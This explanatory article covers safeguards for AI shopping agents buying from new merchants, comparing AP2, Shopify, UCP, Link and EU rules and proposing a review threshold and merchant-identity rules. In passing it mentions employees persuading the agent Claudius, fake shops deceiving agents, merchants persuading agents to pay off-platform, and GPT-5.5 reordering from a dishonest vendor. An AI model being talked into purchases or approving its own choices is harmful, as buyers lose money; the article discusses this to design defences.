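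In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the limits can include a price range, a total budget and a list of allowed payees. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* adds a list of allowed merchants, and an order from any other merchant fails the check. But users don't have to list merchants. A sample in AP2's *a2a extension*, from an older version, has no merchant list, only a request for "some cool red shoes in my size" that the buyer can return.

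A list of allowed merchants doesn't separate new merchants from known ones, because a user could list a shop they have never tried or leave out one they use every week. The merchant itself checks the order against this list, and a dishonest merchant has no reason to reject the order. A user worried about fake shops therefore also needs a list of allowed payees, which the company that supplies the payment credential checks separately.

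Shopify, which hosts online stores, has both demanded human review of agents' purchases and made it optional. Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025) reports that Shopify added a line to its stores' code barring any process that "completes payment without a final review step". Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* quotes a policy calling for a "final human review step", but notes that such rules aren't legally binding. A Shopify engineer quoted in PYMNTS's *Shopify Lays Out New Rules Governing AI Agents* said the added line "doesn't add or remove any rules". Some Shopify stores publish their own instructions for agents. Standards Manual's *Agent Instructions*, for example, forbids agents to complete a payment without the buyer's explicit consent.

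When a shopper connects a personal AI agent to Shopify's Shop app, by default the agent fills in the checkout and the shopper pays. Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents* also describes a setting that lets the agent pay without asking, within a weekly, monthly or total budget. Shopify may regard the budget as consent given in advance, but nobody reviews each order before the agent pays.

The EU's payment rules come closer to a new-merchant rule. Banks can skip the usual two forms of proof of identity when a payee is on the customer's trusted list, but they must ask for both when the customer adds a payee to it. This protects customers from someone who has stolen their password, but it doesn't check whether the payee is honest.

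The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a standard for agents' purchases that Shopify's stores support. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the buyer has to complete each purchase by hand unless the checkout supports AP2. A merchant can also send an order back to the buyer for approval, and the standard lists a "first-purchase policy" and high-value orders as possible reasons. Such a policy can protect an honest shop from orders that its customers didn't want, but merchants decide whether to have one, and a fake shop would not adopt it.

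| System | When a person is involved | Is a new merchant treated differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Approves every purchase | No |
| AP2, user present | Approves every purchase | No |
| AP2, user absent | Approves the limits in advance | Only if the user lists merchants, and then only by whether it is on the list |
| Shopify's Shop app, default | Pays for every purchase | No |
| Shopify's Shop app, with a budget | Sets the budget in advance | No |
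| UCP | Completes every purchase by hand, unless the checkout supports AP2; the merchant can still require approval | Only if the merchant has a first-purchase policy |
| EU trusted beneficiaries | Proves their identity, unless the payee is on their list or another exemption applies | Yes, until the customer lists it |

### Review every first purchase

None of these companies proposes reviewing only first purchases. Link and the Shop app's default setting are stricter because they involve the shopper in every purchase. The nearest equivalent to a first-purchase review is vendor onboarding.

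The main argument for the rule is that, as with vendors, a review before the first payment can prevent the whole loss. The rule is also simple enough for ordinary software to enforce from a list of past purchases, so a merchant can't persuade the agent to skip it. An agent that judged merchants for itself would be easier to persuade, as Anthropic's employees showed with Claudius.

However, nearly all new merchants are probably honest, like the new vendors in the earlier example. A shopper who approves hundreds of honest merchants may stop reading the requests, much as EGF's reviewer kept approving incomplete bank-change forms. The rule would also miss an impostor who has changed a known merchant's bank details.

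### Set a spending limit instead

Shopify already offers spending limits, and Stripe plans to. The shopper sets a limit once instead of approving dozens of purchases. If the limit is $200 a month, a fake shop can take no more than that each month, even if nobody recognises the fraud. The limit also caps the loss if the agent misunderstands an instruction and buys the wrong thing.

A spending limit only caps the loss, and it has to be high enough for the largest legitimate purchase. Someone who wants their agent to book a $900 flight needs a budget that would also let a fake travel site take $900. The shopper could keep the everyday budget low and approve the flight separately, but they would still have to review purchases, choosing them by price instead of by whether the merchant is new.

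Limits can also fail if they apply to each merchant separately. Dakota makes software that controls what agents may pay. According to its documentation, each payee can have its own budget, so adding a payee increases the total an agent can spend. Ten merchants with a $200 limit each could take $2,000 in total. Dakota therefore requires a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments before anyone adds a payee.

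### Verify automatically and ask only when something is wrong

The third approach is to have software check each purchase and involve a person only if a check fails or a lot of money is at stake. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) proposes something close to this. The retailer's system would compare each order with the user's approved limits, and a riskier action, such as a bank transfer, could trigger a fresh confirmation. Luitel is mainly concerned with whether the user authorised the purchase, so most of his proposed checks test the agent rather than the merchant.

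Other companies are working on identifying the merchant. PayPal says trust in AP2 depends for now on lists of approved participants and should later come from internet standards, including proof of domain ownership. Google limits its agentic checkout to selected merchants, so they have in effect been onboarded before the shopper arrives.

Software is good at spotting details such as a lookalike domain, and its checks stay just as thorough over a thousand comparisons. People then see only a few requests, each with a specific reason for suspicion.

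Most automatic checks establish who a merchant is, not whether it is honest. A fraudster who registers a domain can pass a check of who owns it. Checking names or domains would not have stopped the vendors in E-Commerce Bench that delivered less than was ordered or sent defective goods. A curated list can help if whoever runs it removes merchants after complaints, but it also excludes honest merchants that haven't applied yet.

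### How shopping differs from company purchasing

Most of the evidence for checking new vendors comes from companies. Applying it to an agent that shops for one person is an inference, and the comparison fails in several ways.

A company usually onboards a vendor once and then buys from it many times. The paint company's log had nearly 130 order lines per vendor, so if onboarding costs $65 in staff time, that is about 50 cents a line. A shopper may buy a birthday present from a merchant and never return, so the whole cost of the review falls on that one purchase. If shoppers often try new merchants, the rule would also interrupt many purchases.

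Insider fraud largely disappears when people shop for themselves. Hernandez and Barlow stole from their employers, but a shopper has no reason to invent a merchant to steal from their own account. The ACFE's figures on billing schemes are therefore a poor guide to the risk of personal shopping. The remaining danger is outsiders who run fake shops, copy real ones or send bad goods.

When an agent buys for a company, an employee could tell it to order consulting from a shell company the employee owns, and the agent might fill in the forms more convincingly than the employee would have. Someone other than the person who instructed the agent should review the purchase, for the same reason that companies have different people request and approve a vendor.

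With personal purchases, the shopper is both the requester and the approver. In a company, that would be a problem because the requester might be dishonest. A shopper using an agent faces a different problem, which is that they may know only what the agent tells them. A Link customer decides based on a description of at least 100 characters written by the agent. When the agent requests a one-time card number, it also supplies the merchant's name and web address. If a fake shop deceived the agent, the agent would unknowingly pass on the shop's claims, and the shopper would in effect be relying on information from the fraudster.

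Some designs reduce this dependence. According to Stripe, Link itself identifies the seller when a purchase uses one of Stripe's payment tokens instead of a card number. AP2's specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires the approval screen to run on ordinary code, without a language model. The merchant also signs the contents of the order, so the agent can't alter them undetected. But a fake shop can still sign its own orders, because a signature only proves who made the offer.

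Payments also differ in how easily the buyer can get the money back. A cardholder can often dispute a charge when goods don't arrive, while a bank transfer is harder to recover once the fraudster has moved the money. A first purchase by card is therefore less risky than a first payment to a vendor's bank account, the kind of payment companies usually check.

Agents complicate disputes, though. Shopify warns shoppers that they might lose a dispute over a purchase they let an agent pay for, because the store processes the order as if they had placed it themselves. Link's customers take an unauthorised charge to Link, a missing parcel to the merchant, and a wrong choice of product to the company behind the agent. If the merchant doesn't respond within 48 hours, Link will review the case. Luitel points out that AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute but doesn't determine who bears the loss.

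A shopper who has used an online marketplace for years may still be buying from a seller who joined yesterday. If the agent's records contain only the marketplace's name, that seller will look like a familiar merchant. Richmond's "Miscellaneous Vendor" label similarly put many payees under one record. A new seller on a marketplace can be safer than an unknown website, because the marketplace may vet its sellers or refund buyers. But that protection depends on the marketplace's policy, and the buyer may lose it if the seller persuades the agent to pay outside the marketplace.

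### When a review is worth the trouble

A review costs someone's attention, and it sometimes stops an honest purchase. It is worthwhile when the loss it should prevent is greater than these costs:

p × c × L > a + w

- p is the probability that the purchase is fraudulent.
- c is the chance that the reviewer catches a fraud.
- L is the unrecoverable loss, meaning the money that the buyer would not get back through a refund or dispute.
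- a is the cost of the reviewer's attention.
- w is the average cost per review of wrongly refusing honest purchases.

Suppose that 0.5% of first purchases are fraudulent, the reviewer catches 40% of those frauds, and a review takes 30 seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour, or $0.25. These numbers are invented, and w is zero for now. For a purchase with an unrecoverable loss of $80, the expected benefit is:

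0.005 × 0.40 × $80 = $0.16

A review costs $0.25 of attention. With $800 at stake, the benefit is $1.60, so a review is worthwhile. The break-even point is $125, and below that the agent should go ahead without asking.

The relevant amount is the money the shopper can't recover, not the price. If a shopper can expect to recover 90% of a card payment, an $800 purchase puts only $80 at risk, which doesn't justify a review. Paying by bank transfer, with no hope of recovery, puts the full $800 at risk and does justify one. At 90% recovery, the price would have to exceed $1,250 before a review was worth its cost.

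Each of the other inputs can move the threshold a long way:

| Change from the first example | Unrecoverable loss at which a review breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | $125 |
| Reviewer refuses 2% of honest purchases, at a cost of $5 each | About $175 |
| Reviewer catches only 10% of frauds | $500 |
| One first purchase in 7,500 is fraudulent | About $4,700 |

The last row uses the rate calculated earlier for new payees in Europe, which combined the official fraud rate with invented assumptions. That rate probably misses many purchases from bad merchants, but 0.5% may be far too high for ordinary shopping. Nobody has published the rate for first purchases by AI agents, so any fixed dollar threshold is partly a guess.

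The chance of catching a fraud also depends on how many purchases the rule sends for review. If an agent asks about every $15 purchase, the reviewer may start approving requests without reading them and miss a fraudulent $800 one. Reviewing fewer purchases could therefore catch more fraud. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats each purchase separately.

For some merchants, L should include later purchases. If nobody looks at a merchant again after it passes the first review, the amount at risk is everything it could take before someone notices. An $80 monthly subscription that goes unnoticed for a year puts $960 at risk rather than $80, which changes the answer. A company's first check on a vendor is valuable for the same reason, as Barlow's payments to HIC showed.

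An automatic check can make human review much more efficient. Suppose the software flags half of fraudulent merchants and 2% of honest ones, as in the earlier example of mismatched bank account names. If five out of 1,000 first purchases are fraudulent, the software flags about 22 purchases, including two or three of the frauds. The next table shows the expected savings minus the cost of the reviewer's attention, if the buyer can't recover any of the money and the reviewer still catches 40% of the frauds they see.

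| Policy for 1,000 first purchases | Net benefit at $80 each | Net benefit at $800 each |
|---|---|---|
| Review none | $0 | $0 |
| Review all | −$90 | $1,350 |
| Review only flagged purchases | $74 | $794 |

Reviewing only the purchases that the software flags works best for small purchases, but reviewing every purchase is better for large ones because the software misses half of the frauds. This supports asking a person when a check fails or the stake is high. The result for large purchases is sensitive to the fraud rate, though. If only one first purchase in 7,500 were fraudulent, reviewing all 1,000 purchases at $800 each would cost about $207 more than it saved, while reviewing only the flagged ones would still save about $16 more than it cost.

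### A rule for first purchases

A practical rule could combine all three approaches. The shopper would set a total budget covering every merchant and every connected agent. Within that budget, a purchase from a new merchant would trigger an automatic check, and a person would step in only in some cases.

| Purchase | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Known merchant, no important changes, within budget | Buys |
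| New merchant, checks pass, unrecoverable loss below the threshold | Buys, and the wallet records the merchant as new |
| New merchant, any check fails | Asks a person |
| New merchant, unrecoverable loss above the threshold | Asks a person, even if the checks pass |
| Bank transfer to an account the buyer hasn't paid before | Asks a person, who confirms the account through a contact the agent didn't supply |

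The threshold could start at $125 if the shopper accepts the invented numbers above, and change as real data come in. Small purchases would mostly go through without a pause, like the purchases that companies exempt from full onboarding. The last row applies to known merchants too, because the only thing that changed in the Weld County fraud was the bank account. A shopper who rarely makes bank transfers would hardly notice this rule.

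Developers could build this on existing systems such as AP2, which lets them define new kinds of limit if they specify the data format and how to evaluate it. The company that supplies the payment credential would be the natural one to enforce a limit on new merchants, because it can see the buyer's past payments and the merchant can't be trusted to report that it is new.

#### What the reviewer should see

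A reviewer catches more if the screen contains information that didn't come from the agent. It should show:

- the merchant's legal name and web domain, as verified by the payment company, with a warning if either resembles one the buyer already uses
- the reason for the review, such as "first purchase" or "the account name doesn't match"
- the full price, any repeat charges, and how much the buyer could probably recover if the goods never came
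- the return policy, since an agent that pays through the Shop app also accepts the store's policy on the buyer's behalf
- the buyer's original instruction next to the order, so that a request to find a shirt doesn't turn into a purchase
- how the agent found the merchant, for example through a search, an advertisement or an email.

The screen can still show the agent's own description if it is labeled as the agent's. For an expensive purchase, the reviewer should also be able to open the merchant's site independently or call the merchant on a number from another source. Without such a check, reading the screen carefully may help little.

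The company that runs the agent could measure how well this works by occasionally sending reviewers fake merchants and counting how many they refuse. The results would replace the invented 40% with a real figure and show whether reviewers become less attentive as the number of requests grows.

#### How to decide that a merchant is known

For card purchases, the wallet can build the merchant's identity key from the web domain and the merchant's account number at the payment processor. For bank transfers, it should use the account number and the name on the account. On a marketplace, it needs both the marketplace and the marketplace's identifier for the seller. The key should not be the merchant's display name, because anyone can copy it.

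AP2's format for describing a merchant can hold some of this information. It requires an identifier and a name, and the website is optional. But one of AP2's sample payee lists omits the identifier and gives only a name and a website.

If only part of the key matches, the software should treat the merchant as new until a further check shows the reason for the difference. An honest shop may have changed payment processors, which the software could confirm by checking that the shop's established domain now leads to the new processor account. A familiar name on an unfamiliar domain is more suspicious, particularly if the domain differs from the known one by one character.

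The purchase history should belong to the buyer's wallet rather than to a single agent, so that a shop someone has used for years doesn't count as new when they install a different agent. Keeping the history in the wallet also preserves it when an agent's conversation gets too long, which is how the agents in E-Commerce Bench lost their records. The agent should not be able to add to the list of known merchants, because it would then be approving its own choices.

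#### When a merchant should stop being known

After the first payment, a merchant should still count as new until the order has arrived complete and, for goods that may be defective, the buyer has had time to test them. GPT-5.5 reordered smartphones from a dishonest vendor before the first customers could have returned theirs. While the merchant counts as new, a second order should go through the same checks as the first, and the software should compare the combined amount of both orders with the threshold.

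After that, the merchant should lose its known status if:

- its bank account, web domain, processor account or legal owner changes
- it asks for a different method of payment, such as a transfer instead of a card
- an order is much larger than any it has already delivered, for example more than three times as large
- goods fail to arrive, or the buyer disputes a charge
- the buyer hasn't purchased anything from it for a year.

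The limits of three times and one year are judgement calls. The first limit guards against a fraudster who fills a small order properly to prepare for a larger theft. The second guards against someone who takes over an abandoned shop's domain or account, much as an employee might revive a dormant vendor. A limit shorter than a year would catch more takeovers but also flag seasonal merchants, such as a shop someone uses only for Christmas presents.

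A merchant that loses its known status doesn't always need human review. A $20 order from a shop the buyer last used 13 months ago can go straight to payment if it passes the automatic checks. A new bank account does need human review, because a transfer may be impossible to recover and a phone call to the real merchant is little trouble by comparison.
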